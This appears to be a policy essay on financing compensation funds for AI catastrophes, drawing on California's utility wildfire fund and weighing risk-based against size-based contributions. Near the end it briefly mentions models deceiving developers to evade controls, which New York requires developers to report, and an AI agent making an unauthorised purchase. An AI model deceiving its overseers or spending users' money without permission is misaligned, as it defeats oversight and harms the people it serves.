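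Preventing damage may be a better investment than saving to pay for it. The Authority estimates that a coordinated effort to protect homes in the most dangerous neighbourhoods could reduce the capital needed from $36 billion to less than $24 billion. Homeowners and local governments would have to do most of that work. A utility can make its lines less likely to start a fire, but it has much less influence over how many houses burn afterwards.

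### Criticisms of the fund

Consumer groups think the state asks too little of the utilities. Consumer Watchdog's *Opposition to CEA Recommendations Limiting Wildfire Survivors' Rights* (2026), a letter to legislative leaders, objects that the April study "remarkably fails to place any blame on utilities themselves". The letter blames utilities' misconduct for a substantial share of the major fires of the past decade and calls for reforms that give them reasons to reduce future costs. Firehouse's *Utilities Threaten Action if CA Legislators Fail to Limit Liabilities for Wildfires* (2026) quotes Joy Chen, who runs an organisation for fire survivors, as arguing that companies that repeatedly cause catastrophic harm "must be held accountable, not protected and enriched".

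The fund's contributions are open to this criticism because a utility does not lower its payments by being careful. Defenders can reply that safety certificates, executive pay and the CPUC's review after a fire give utilities other reasons to be careful. This is reasonable, but the review takes years and the cap limits what shareholders can lose.

The California Earthquake Authority suggests that a future fund could reduce shareholders' contributions over time for utilities that perform well on wildfire risk. That would be a step towards risk-based charging. However, the authority is wary of large shareholder contributions in general, because investors respond by demanding higher returns, which customers eventually pay for.

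Baratta (2026), in *Wildfire Survivors Push Back Against Newsom-Led Utility Bailout*, accuses the three utilities of repeatedly trying to make customers pay for the companies' incompetence. Their average household electricity bills rose by more than 37% between 2020 and 2025, and their rates are now two to three times the national average. The fund accounts for little of this increase. Its charge is about $3 a month, while all wildfire-related costs together add $13 to $24 a month, depending on the utility.

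The best defence of the customer charge is that the fund lowers the utilities' borrowing costs. Legislative analysts estimate that each extra percentage point on those costs adds about $5 a month to a household's bill. If the fund has kept them even one point lower, it has saved customers more than they paid into it. Nobody can observe what the utilities would have paid without the fund, but a saving of that size is believable, because a company rated below investment grade typically pays one or two points more than a company just above that threshold. This argument supports having a well-financed fund, but it is a much weaker justification for a charge on shareholders that doesn't depend on how careful they are.

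Smaller private utilities face the same liability without the fund's protection. In submissions to the April study, some of them supported a redesigned fund with more flexible terms, and the California Earthquake Authority agrees that their contributions should reflect their risk, size and financial capacity. At the flat price per customer account that the state offered in 2019, a small utility with few lines in dangerous areas would have subsidised riskier members. Smaller AI developers might also stay out of a voluntary fund if its price ignored differences in risk.

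### Whether state insurance would charge by risk

The California Earthquake Authority's April study also considers replacing the fund with state insurance for utilities. Under one option, the state would sell each utility a policy with a premium that "could be risk-based", reflecting the payouts expected each year. The premium could exclude the cost of very large, unlikely fires if taxpayers or others shared it. The Authority does not make risk-based pricing a requirement, and it expects that setting premiums for utilities with different risks would be difficult because estimates of wildfire liability are so uncertain.

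Accurate premiums might not improve safety much anyway, because utilities could pass them on to customers. Managers would then be affected only indirectly, for example if the CPUC or angry customers questioned why the premiums were so high. The option gives managers a stronger incentive by making the utility pay part of each actual loss, which also removes the need to estimate risk. A large utility would cover roughly the first $1 billion, often through insurance or self-insurance, and then 20% of the rest, up to a cap of about $4 billion in Edison's case. After an $11 billion fire, its 20% share would be $2 billion.

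Another option has no risk-based charge for the largest losses. The utilities would jointly insure themselves for annual losses up to about $4 billion, which the modellers expect losses to exceed about once in ten years. The state would pay for anything above that and could raise the money afterwards through a temporary sales tax, which shoppers throughout California would pay whichever utility had caused the fires. In a year with $25 billion of losses, the state would owe $21 billion, which a half-cent tax would take about six years to raise.

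The study does include a proposal for reinsurance priced according to risk, but the customers would be home insurers and not utilities.

### The fight over liability in 2026

In August 2026 Governor Newsom tried to reduce the utilities' liability for wildfires. *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) describes his plan to pay survivors faster and restrict insurers' right to recover their costs from utilities. He also wanted to cap some claims and make it harder to sue over emotional harm.

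The restriction on insurers mattered most financially. The California Earthquake Authority had estimated that abolishing subrogation would cut the cost of wildfire settlements by 35% to 40%. Home insurers would bear that cost instead and pass at least some of it on through higher premiums. There is a case for shifting the cost this way, since premiums vary with the danger to each home and electricity charges mostly do not. But it would also have relieved utilities of much of the cost of the damage they cause, regardless of how careful they were. Insurers warned of higher prices in a market where many homeowners already struggle to find cover.

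Legislators rejected most of the plan and filed a narrower bill, SB 492. It would have paid survivors faster, strengthened the fund, capped lawyers' fees and stopped insurers from selling their claims to hedge funds. It would still have let insurers sue the utilities. The chief executives of PG&E and Edison told legislators that the bill would not provide a lasting solution, and Newsom agreed, according to Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026). The Assembly adjourned on September 1 without voting on it.

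On August 31, while the Legislature was considering the narrower bill, PG&E's shares fell by 20% and Edison's by 23%. They rose by 6% and 8.9% the next day, when the bill died, but both remained about 15% below their price before the fall. Shareholders evidently still have a lot to lose from wildfires. But PG&E's shares fell almost as far as Edison's, even though Edison's fire had strained the fund. The losses reflected what investors expected from the Legislature much more than how well either company maintained its lines.

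PG&E responded by postponing $2 billion of capital spending. Edison did not do the same, but Fitch changed the outlook on Edison's credit rating to negative. Pizarro called for a special legislative session before the end of the year, and Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026) reports his estimate that the uncertainty was adding hundreds of millions of dollars to debt costs. The dispute was still unsettled in late October, though Walters (2026), in *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot*, thought Newsom might try again. His term as governor ends in January 2027, and without a deal before then, a new governor and many new legislators will inherit the problem.

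## The case for charging each developer by its estimated risk

A compensation fund pays for damage that the responsible developer would otherwise have to pay for, at least until the developer ran out of money. The fund therefore removes one of the developer's incentives to prevent the damage. Supporters of risk-based contributions argue that contributions must restore that incentive by falling when a developer makes its models safer. They also think it unfair to make careful developers pay for the risks that careless ones take.

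Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that national compensation funds create more moral hazard than any other form of insurance. His example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets its money mainly from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, however well an oil company maintains its equipment. Trout bases this ranking on theory and common sense rather than accident rates, and he accepts that such a fund can be reasonable alongside strict regulation. California's wildfire fund has the fixed contributions he objects to, but the state combined it with safety certificates and compulsory prevention plans.

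### What a safeguard is worth to the developer that buys it

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, could each cause a catastrophe costing $20 billion. The yearly chance is 0.5% each for A and B and 2% for C, so the expected losses are $100 million a year each for A and B and $400 million for C. A fund that covers these losses in full needs an average of $600 million a year. C can cut its chance to 1% with a safeguard that costs $150 million a year. The safeguard reduces the expected loss by $200 million a year, so society gains $50 million a year if C buys it. Whether C gains depends on who pays for its catastrophes and how.

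| Arrangement | C's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | C's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with a fixed fee | the fee | the fee | $0 |
| Fund in which C pays 20%, based on size | $120m | $80m | $40m |
| Fund with equal shares, recalculated yearly | $200m | $133m | $67m |
| No fund, and C owns $8 billion | $160m | $80m | $80m |
| Fund with exact risk-based contributions | $400m | $200m | $200m |

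With equal shares, the safeguard cuts the fund's yearly needs from $600 million to $400 million, but C receives only a third of the saving and A and B receive the rest. With no fund, C can lose at most the $8 billion it owns, so it ignores the other $12 billion of damage. The safeguard costs $150 million, and C saves more than that only if its contribution is based on its risk. The other three funds give C less reason to buy the safeguard than it would have with no fund.

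This last result depends on the size of the catastrophe. Let *d* be the reduction in the yearly chance, *L* the damage, *W* what the developer owns and *s* its fixed share of the fund's costs. The developer's yearly saving is

- *d* × *L* with exact risk-based contributions,
- *d* × *s* × *L* with a fixed share of a total that the fund recalculates, and
- *d* × the smaller of *W* and *L* with no fund.

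If the damage exceeds what the developer owns, a fund with fixed shares weakens its incentive to take care whenever *s* × *L* is less than *W*. A third of $20 billion is $6.7 billion, which is less than C's $8 billion. But if the catastrophe cost $100 billion, C's third would be $33 billion, and equal shares would give C more reason to take care than ordinary liability does. A fixed fee would never do this, because C pays the same amount whatever it does.

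A retention is another way to restore the incentive, but C is too poor for it to work. Each $1 billion that C has to pay itself raises its savings from the safeguard by $10 million a year. C would therefore need a retention of $15 billion to justify the purchase, but it owns only $8 billion. Even if C had to pay all $8 billion first and the fund split the remaining $12 billion equally, the safeguard would save C $120 million a year, which is still too little.

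### What the theory requires

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that being unable to pay for all the harm they might cause leads people to take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. It also gives them little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Similarly, accurately priced full cover would cost C $400 million a year, but without cover C expects to lose only $160 million a year. A fund that charges C for its full risk therefore has to be compulsory.

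Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined how compulsory insurance affects the care people take. Suppose someone with $100,000 could cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, a precaution that reduces the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100 in expected liability. If the law requires $500,000 of insurance and the insurer can observe the precaution, taking it lowers the premium by $500, so the person has a stronger reason to do so.

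If the insurer cannot observe a customer's precautions, it cannot lower the premium to reward them, and compulsory insurance tends to make people less careful. The insurer pays for much of the harm, and the premium leaves the customer with less to lose. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require a minimum level of assets instead of insurance. The best minimum is lower than the full harm, because requiring enough assets to cover all of it would exclude some people who ought to take part in the activity.

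The theory therefore supports risk-based contributions only if the fund can see how careful its members are. Some precautions are much easier to see than others. In his earlier article, Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer may be able to verify cheaply, with how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. A fund for AI could probably check whether a developer had installed a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It would have more trouble telling whether managers listen when a safety team asks them to delay a release.

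The fund does not have to estimate risk exactly. C gains from buying the safeguard if its bill falls by more than $150 million, so the fund has to recognise more than three-quarters of the true reduction in risk. An error in the level of risk matters less for incentives than an error in the change. If the fund thought C's chance was 3% before the safeguard and 2% after it, it would overcharge C by $200 million every year, but the safeguard would still cut C's bill by $200 million.

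Regular bills may also influence managers more than a remote threat. Trout describes risk-based premiums as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. He thinks this would help at AI companies, where founders tend to be optimistic and competition pushes them to release models quickly. A manager who gives little thought to a 2% chance of disaster will still notice a bill for $400 million. Premiums also have an advantage in timing, because penalties can come years after a catastrophe. In California, the regulator proposed its first decision under the fund's rules seven years after one of the fires involved.

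### Who pays for whose risk

In the same example, equal contributions make A and B subsidise C. Each developer pays $200 million a year, which is twice the expected losses of A or B but half of C's $400 million. If C instead pays 20% of the total because it is small, it contributes $120 million, and A and B cover the other $280 million of its expected losses. C can spend the money it saves on computing power or lower prices and take customers from safer rivals.

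A subsidy can also keep a product that does more harm than good on the market. Suppose C's model earns $250 million a year before any contribution or spending on the safeguard. Running it costs at least $350 million a year, counting $150 million for the safeguard and $200 million in remaining expected damage. If every developer contributes an equal $200 million, C can skip the safeguard, still make a profit and keep the model on the market. With a risk-based contribution, it loses at least $100 million a year, so it has to find a cheaper safeguard or withdraw the model.

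A full charge for risk can deter developers from offering worthwhile models, because a model may be worth much more to its users than it earns for its developer. Shavell similarly argues that compulsory insurance can exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm but who cannot afford the premium beforehand. A start-up with a valuable product and little cash could be in that position.

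If membership were voluntary, A and B would probably leave a fund that charged them double, and C would have to cover its own $400 million. Compulsory membership prevents this adverse selection, but A and B still pay too much, so they have good reason to lobby against the fund.

The fairness argument is weaker when high risk does not come from carelessness. C's models might be riskier because hospitals and power companies use them for difficult work, and a risk-based contribution would charge C for that too. Supporters can reply that C earns money from this work and should bear its costs, including the expected harm. That principle is reasonable, but it differs from punishing carelessness, and C would pass some of the cost on to the hospitals through higher prices.

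### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals apply these ideas to AI in different ways. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them for it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that a developer's rivals pay any damages the developer cannot. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes industry funds for victims who have little hope of winning in court.

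| | Government indemnity | Shared residual liability | Guarantee schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Developers of models above a computing threshold | The other frontier developers | AI companies, through a separate scheme for each sector |
| When | For each training run | After a catastrophe | In advance |
| Which losses | Disasters that private insurers cannot cover | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay | Harm that nobody could foresee, or that is too hard to litigate |
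| Main answer to moral hazard | A fee that follows estimated risk | The responsible developer pays first, until its money runs out | Contributions that follow risk |

### A government fee for each training run

Under Trout's scheme, a developer whose models exceeded a threshold of "effective compute" would pay a fee for every training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Effective compute is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. In return, the government would indemnify the developer, covering the cost of disasters too large to insure. Trout prefers this to a government guarantee for private insurers because the government could then influence the developers directly. An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey how likely those disasters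 were.

Trout wants to avoid a weakness in how the United States has charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity. Each plant's fee was its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator that trained its staff better or replaced old valves would have paid the same. Trout argues that the only precaution this could encourage was designing a smaller plant.

Trout's own proposed fee could have a similar weakness. He recommends making it a function of effective compute, and his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. If the fee depended only on compute, two developers with equally large models would pay the same regardless of their safeguards. C's safeguard would lower its fee only if it led the experts to lower their estimate for every model of that size. Trout also mentions individual fees and expects developers to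 reduce them by dealing with the risks covered by the survey. This would work only if the government included each developer's safeguards in the calculation, and Trout does not explain how it would do so.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Each developer would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money according to a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers each give $10 million, the project receives $90 million, of which the government pays $60 million. If one developer gives $30 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that benefits several developers, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

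Money spent on research is not available to victims, so the government would have to pay them from its other revenue. The scheme is therefore closer to a tax than to a compensation fund. Trout compares it to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity imposes on others. He accepts that even a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction. But a fee charged in advance can still discourage developers from risking it, unlike a payment due only after the disaster.

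By 2025 Trout had turned to private institutions. His later article recommends requiring the few most advanced developers to carry insurance of about $2 billion or more against named catastrophes. They could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. He hopes they would respond by forming a mutual, which they would own and which would return any surplus to them. If they failed to cooperate, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at much higher prices. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover and charge 6% to 10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

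The proposed minimum looks low for a catastrophe of $20 billion. If an accurately priced policy covered the first $2 billion and C's own $8 billion came next, the safeguard would save C $100 million a year. That is more than the $80 million it would save C without insurance, but less than the $150 million it costs. Trout doubts that raising the stakes beyond a certain level of damage would change safety efforts much. If he is right, this calculation overstates the limit's importance. He also expects a mutual to fund safety research and to let members put pressure on one another, and neither effect depends on the premium.

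In 2026, Trout and colleagues still proposed that the government pay for losses above what the insurers and the mutual could cover. They suggested that it could ask for premiums and security measures in return. But Trout warned in a 2025 article that "considerable work remains" before tools such as prediction markets could help a government set premiums by risk.

### Rivals who pay the excess

Friedman, a law student when he published the proposal, bases it on the associations that protect customers of failed insurance companies in the United States. When an insurer becomes insolvent, the other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims. Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. The assessment is retrospective, so nobody would pay until a catastrophe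 happened.

Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard is to make the developer responsible for the harm spend all its own money before the fund pays. In the example, C would still stand to lose its $8 billion, so the safeguard would still save it $80 million a year. The rule keeps the incentive C would have with no fund but does not strengthen it.

Any improvement has to come mainly from C's rivals. Suppose A and B also own $8 billion each, and each has to pay $6 billion if C causes a catastrophe. The safeguard would reduce what each expects to pay for C's catastrophes by $60 million a year. But a safer C would owe a smaller share of the catastrophes A and B cause, so A and B would each expect to pay $8 million a year more for the other's. Each would save a net $52 million a year. Together with the $80 million C would save, that makes $184 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.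 If A and B each gave C $40 million a year towards it, all three would be better off.

Friedman hopes developers will make agreements roughly like this. They could commit to outside audits and common safety practices, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A company that builds such a tool may now struggle to profit from it, because others can copy it, and may fall behind its rivals in releasing better models. If it had to help pay for its rivals' catastrophes, it would benefit from giving them the tool. Friedman suggests exempting these agreements from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A and B would still have to find out what C was doing and make sure it kept to the agreement.

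Dividing the excess according to riskiness adds little to C's own incentive. C's share matters only if A or B causes a catastrophe, which has a chance of about 1% a year. The safeguard would reduce that share, saving C an average of $16 million a year if it could pay any bill. But C would owe $9.6 billion of the excess from A's catastrophe without the safeguard and $8 billion with it, and would lose everything it owned in either case. One developer's catastrophe could therefore bankrupt another and still leave the victims short of money.

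The measure of riskiness also responds less to care than its name suggests. Friedman would approximate it with a formula, as the US deposit insurer does for banks, using inputs such as computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman's shorter version of the argument, mentions only computing power and revenue. All these inputs measure size, so if the formula used only them, C's safeguard would not change its share. But the inputs are only examples, and a regulator could add measures of safety.

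Friedman worries that waiting for the responsible developer to fail could be harmful. The company might be close to an important advance in safety, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner. He therefore considers making rivals pay earlier, for example once damages pass a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company can afford. That would bring back some moral hazard. To limit it, he suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the responsible developer must repay, and denying that developer government grants and legal protections.

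Friedman also argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful. Under ordinary liability, the public bears the losses that a reckless developer cannot pay for. Under his scheme, other developers bear them, and they are better placed than the public to notice recklessness and object to it. This is plausible in an industry with few members and a lot of shared expertise. But as he acknowledges, if courts rarely hold developers liable, rivals have little to fear and so little reason to watch one another.

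### Schemes for harm that nobody could foresee

Erdélyi and Erdélyi start with harms for which courts might not hold anyone liable. They argue that most legal liability depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that some AI systems fail in ways people do not expect. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing pictures in which only the wolves were in snow. The system relied on the snow and mistook huskies in snow for wolves. If a medical system made a similar mistake, a patient might be unable to prove that its developer should have foreseen it.

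The proposed schemes would compensate such victims, as well as people whose cases were too expensive or complicated to take to court. A victim would file a claim and, if they accepted payment, give up the right to sue. Existing regulators would run a separate scheme for each sector, such as health care or finance. Membership would be compulsory, and the AI industry, not taxpayers or users, would provide all the money.

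A developer has no financial reason to prevent harm for which no court will hold it liable, unless the harm drives away customers. A scheme covering such harm would therefore do little to weaken existing incentives, and charging developers according to their risk would give them a new incentive to prevent it. Moral hazard is a greater danger for claims that victims could have won in court at great expense, because there the scheme replaces a real threat of liability.

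A fund might be able to charge developers for harm that nobody can foresee by learning how often each kind of AI system fails in unexpected ways. Similarly, a fire insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing contributions on criteria such as the compensation victims might have obtained in court, and borrowing methods that financial regulators use to assess banks and insurers. Such estimates should work best for failures that are individually surprising but fairly common, and would be much less useful for a catastrophe that had never happened.

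Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also collect the money in advance, because victims could then rely on it being there and companies would be more willing to accept charges that vary with risk. Collecting after an event would burden companies when the event might already have put them in difficulty, which is a serious objection to Friedman's scheme. However, collecting in advance might raise more than the scheme needs, and a large pool of money can encourage carelessness.

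In 2020 Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought it very unlikely that AI would cause losses large enough to exhaust a scheme, so they saw no need for further contributions after a loss, though they added that this might change. A $20 billion catastrophe could easily exhaust a scheme designed for a single sector, so their proposal suits frequent, moderate harms better than the disasters that concern Trout and Friedman.

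They "strongly favor" contributions that vary with risk, because these discourage carelessness and treat members more fairly. They acknowledge that flat contributions are simpler, more transparent and cheaper to administer.

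## The case for equal or size-based contributions

Equal and size-based contributions are simple to administer. A fund that charges every member the same sum needs only a list of members, and one that charges by size also needs one audited number from each. Erdélyi and Erdélyi take four goals for any charging method from a survey of guarantee schemes in finance: low running costs, equal treatment of similar members, a broad and predictable source of money, and no encouragement of carelessness. A simple levy has low running costs and raises predictable sums, but it can encourage carelessness. Whether it treats similar members equally depends on what counts as similar.

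Few writers on AI compensation defend simple levies at length. Some base payments on a measure of size without justifying the choice, and others do not specify a formula. A supporter therefore has to build much of the case from arguments made for other purposes.

### A levy that can start at once

New York has already enacted a simple levy on frontier developers through the RAISE Act, its AI safety law, but the money pays for oversight, not for victims. The levy applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These companies must share the running costs of a new state office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version in March 2026, and developers have to register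 by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state would probably have needed much longer than those nine months to agree with developers on a way to score their risk.

A company can't easily dispute whether it has passed the two thresholds. However, the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* charges developers "in pro rata shares" without naming the measure that determines each share. The more serious legal threat is a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. DWT thinks New York's could be a prime target. A risk-based levy would face the same threat.

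A supporter of risk-based charging could reply that an early start is worth less than it seems. Tran lists raising enough capital among the main difficulties of collective funds, and a modest levy raises it slowly. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, the head of the French developer Mistral has proposed a levy of 1.0% to 1.5% on revenue from AI model sales in Europe to support cultural industries. If a compensation fund charged developers 1% of their revenue, and their combined annual revenue was $100 billion, it would collect $1 billion a year. Ignoring interest, it would take 20 years to save enough for one $20 billion catastrophe.

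A temporary formula can also become permanent. California still collects for its original wildfire fund by the shares it fixed in 2019.

### Paying victims first

Another argument is that a fund exists mainly to pay victims, and that regulators and courts can deal with carelessness. People harmed by AI seldom receive money at present. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found compensation in 65 cases, or 6.13% of the total, which implies a sample of about 1,060. AI companies paid in 53 of those cases. Not all of the other incidents produced a valid claim, and some companies may have settled privately, so the figure does not measure how many people went unpaid.

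Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), argues that deterrence and redress are separate aims. In principle, a state can deter carelessness without making the careless company pay all the compensation, provided that something else holds the company to account. New York roughly separates the two aims in this way. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, legislators want developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law pursues this goal by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and the levy does nothing to advance it.

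This division only works if the other incentives are strong. New York can fine a developer $1 million for a first failure to report or for inaccurate information, and up to $3 million for later violations. Fines this small would not persuade a reluctant company to buy a safeguard against catastrophe that might cost $150 million a year, as in the earlier three-developer example. Lawsuits are a bigger threat, but the judgment-proof problem weakens them for the losses that a fund is most useful for.

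How members split the bill also matters less to victims than this argument implies. Victims receive the same compensation whether the fund charges by risk or by revenue, unless disputes over the formula delay the fund or leave it short of money.

### How superfunds and no-fault funds would raise money

Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, takes Vermont's Climate Superfund Act as a model. The act applies to companies responsible for more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions over roughly twenty years. Each company owes a proportional share of the state's costs from climate damage, such as the floods of July 2023, even if the company was not negligent. Frazier suggests that states could bill AI developers similarly. If cyberattacks increased over five years and a meaningful fraction were traceable to advances in AI, the developers would repay part of the public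 money spent on recovery. Large companies that caused unemployment by adopting AI too quickly would also pay. Such a fund would mainly reimburse governments, so individual victims would still need another source of compensation.

Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than people expect, because a few companies dominate the market. In 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large models suitable for many uses), and some of their products had more than 100 million monthly users. But the comparison with climate change is weakest here. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so emissions measure a company's contribution to the harm quite well. The number of users is a poorer measure of AI risk, because a million people using a chatbot for homework create less danger than a million using a model that will help anyone break into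 a computer network.

Vermont's approach also lacks the main advantage of a simple levy. Frazier expects companies to fight their bills for months or years, partly by arguing that the state is punishing them for conduct that was legal at the time. A levy on future revenue would be less open to that objection because it wouldn't be a charge for past harm.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault compensation schemes that would pay for harm by AI agents once administrators had verified the harm and confirmed that it belonged to a covered category. Victims would not have to show that anybody was careless. A pilot might cover unauthorised payments above some minimum amount by financial agents. The minimum would probably exclude the best-known case, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

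Haykel's precedents draw on industry money, but he does not propose a formula for dividing the cost among AI companies. He explains that any formula would be hard to set because there is too little data on losses to estimate suitable contribution rates. The lack of data counts against charging by risk, at least at first. It is also a problem for a simple levy, because the administrators still have to decide how much to collect in total.

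He also worries about moral hazard and, if membership is voluntary, adverse selection. As one remedy, he discusses paying victims quickly and then recovering the money from the company responsible, as the US oil-spill fund tries to do. This supports a simple levy, because companies that may have to repay the fund have a reason to be careful, and nobody has to estimate their risk in advance. But the fund cannot recover more than the company has. The law firm CMS asks whether a central fund should pay at all when the manufacturer was clearly negligent and can afford the damages.

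Pearl's proposed fund for victims of self-driving car crashes, which Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe, has the clearest size-based levy. Manufacturers and buyers would both pay a tax on each car sold, because both benefit from the technology. The federal road-safety regulator would run the fund, and victims who accepted its money would give up the right to sue. To join, manufacturers would have to share data and take part in a programme to improve their designs. Pearl relies on these conditions, rather than the size of the levy, to make cars safer.

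*Who Foots the Bill?* proposes using public money to compensate only for harm from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI systems under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises these tests shares responsibility for the results. Tran also fears that making small companies pay for all the harm would drive them out of the market and leave it to the largest.

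| Proposal | Who pays | How much each pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI superfund | Developers and large companies that adopt AI | A share of public costs after the harm, perhaps guided by numbers of models and users |
| No-fault fund for AI agents | The AI industry | Undecided, with possible recovery from the company responsible |
| Self-driving car fund | Manufacturers and buyers | A tax on each sale |
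| Sandbox scheme | Taxpayers | No separate charge on companies |

### Revenue, computing power or users

Supporters of size-based contributions can argue that size already follows risk, since more capable models can do more damage and widely used models can do it more often. A model's expected harm is the number of times people use it multiplied by the average harm per use, and size is a reasonable guide to the number of uses. That may be good enough for everyday injuries. Size is a weaker guide to the risk of catastrophe, because a single user who gets help with a biological weapon could cause one. That risk depends mostly on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

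The choice of measure can greatly change what each developer pays. The invented developers Alder, Birch and Cedar have revenue of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Suppose that Alder runs a popular free chatbot and has 70% of all users, Birch sells mainly to businesses and has 10%, and Cedar has 20%. Alder and Birch each use 35% of the computing power. Cedar uses the other 30%, because it is a newcomer that spends heavily before it earns much. A fund that needs $900 million would charge them as follows.

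| Measure of size | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $540m | $270m | $90m |
| Computing power | $315m | $315m | $270m |
| Number of users | $630m | $90m | $180m |

Each company pays least under a different measure, so each would lobby for a different one.

Revenue is the easiest measure to audit and the closest to ability to pay. It favours newcomers and developers that give their models away, even though anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. Companies with other large businesses complicate the calculation. If the fund counted all of Google's revenue, Google's contribution would partly reflect its search advertising. If the fund counted only revenue from AI, Google would have some freedom to decide how much that was. Lawmakers have taken both approaches. New York counts a developer's total revenue, including that of its affiliates, but a bill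 from Senator Bernie Sanders applies to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*.

Basing contributions on revenue also helps when harm crosses borders. CMS points out that a company might pay a levy in one country while its system does damage in another. A fund could reduce this problem by charging companies for sales in its own country. Charging for the computing power used in training would not solve it in the same way, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it everywhere.

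Computing power is a better guide to what a model can do, which is presumably why New York uses it as a threshold. But the amount used in training does not show how many people later use the model. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so at a fixed rate they would pay less and less for the same danger. Unless the fund exempted safety research, a developer would also pay extra for running safety tests on its own chips.

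Charging by number of users, one of the figures Frazier mentions, would favour companies that sell to businesses, because a hospital would count the same as a person asking for recipes, and one customer may run thousands of agents. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would measure use more accurately. Fortune (2026) describes American proposals to tax AI by tokens, by data centres' energy use, and by company equity. These taxes would help displaced workers or share out the industry's wealth, but a compensation fund could calculate contributions in the same ways.

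Supporters of risk-based charging object that none of these measures falls when a developer installs a better safeguard. The charge therefore discourages the use of a safe model as much as the use of a dangerous one.

### When a risk score is wrong

A supporter of simple levies could make the next three objections to risk scores, which the published proposals for AI funds do not develop.

A mistaken score can lead the fund to overcharge a careful company. If the fund overlooked Birch's better safeguards, Birch would pay $450 million instead of $300 million, and its two less careful rivals would pay too little. A company that had spent heavily on safety would find this hard to accept.

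But simple levies charge the wrong company too. Charging by revenue makes Alder pay $540 million instead of $360 million, a larger error than the mistaken score produces. Equal contributions produce an error of only $60 million in this example, but that is a coincidence. The better argument for a simple levy is that members know the formula in advance and can plan for it, whereas new assessments could change their bills sharply every year.

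Risk scores could also discourage developers from looking for problems. New York requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives the developer to evade its controls, generally within 72 hours of learning of them. Suppose two developers each have ten such cases a year. One monitors its models closely and catches eight, and the other catches two. If a fund scored developers by the number of reports, the more careful company would look four times as dangerous, and both would have a reason to monitor less. Under a size-based levy, reporting an incident would not raise a company's contribution.

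A fund could avoid the worst of this by rewarding good monitoring and charging more when a developer cannot show what its models are doing. It could also pay outsiders to run the same tests on every developer's models. Outside tests are less helpful for models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send New York regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, but they write those summaries themselves.

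Finally, large companies might shape the score to keep out competitors. They employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models, so a fund would probably ask for their advice. They could recommend requirements that they already meet but newcomers cannot afford. A $20 million mandatory audit, for example, would take 0.03% of Alder's revenue but 4% of a smaller developer's $500 million revenue.

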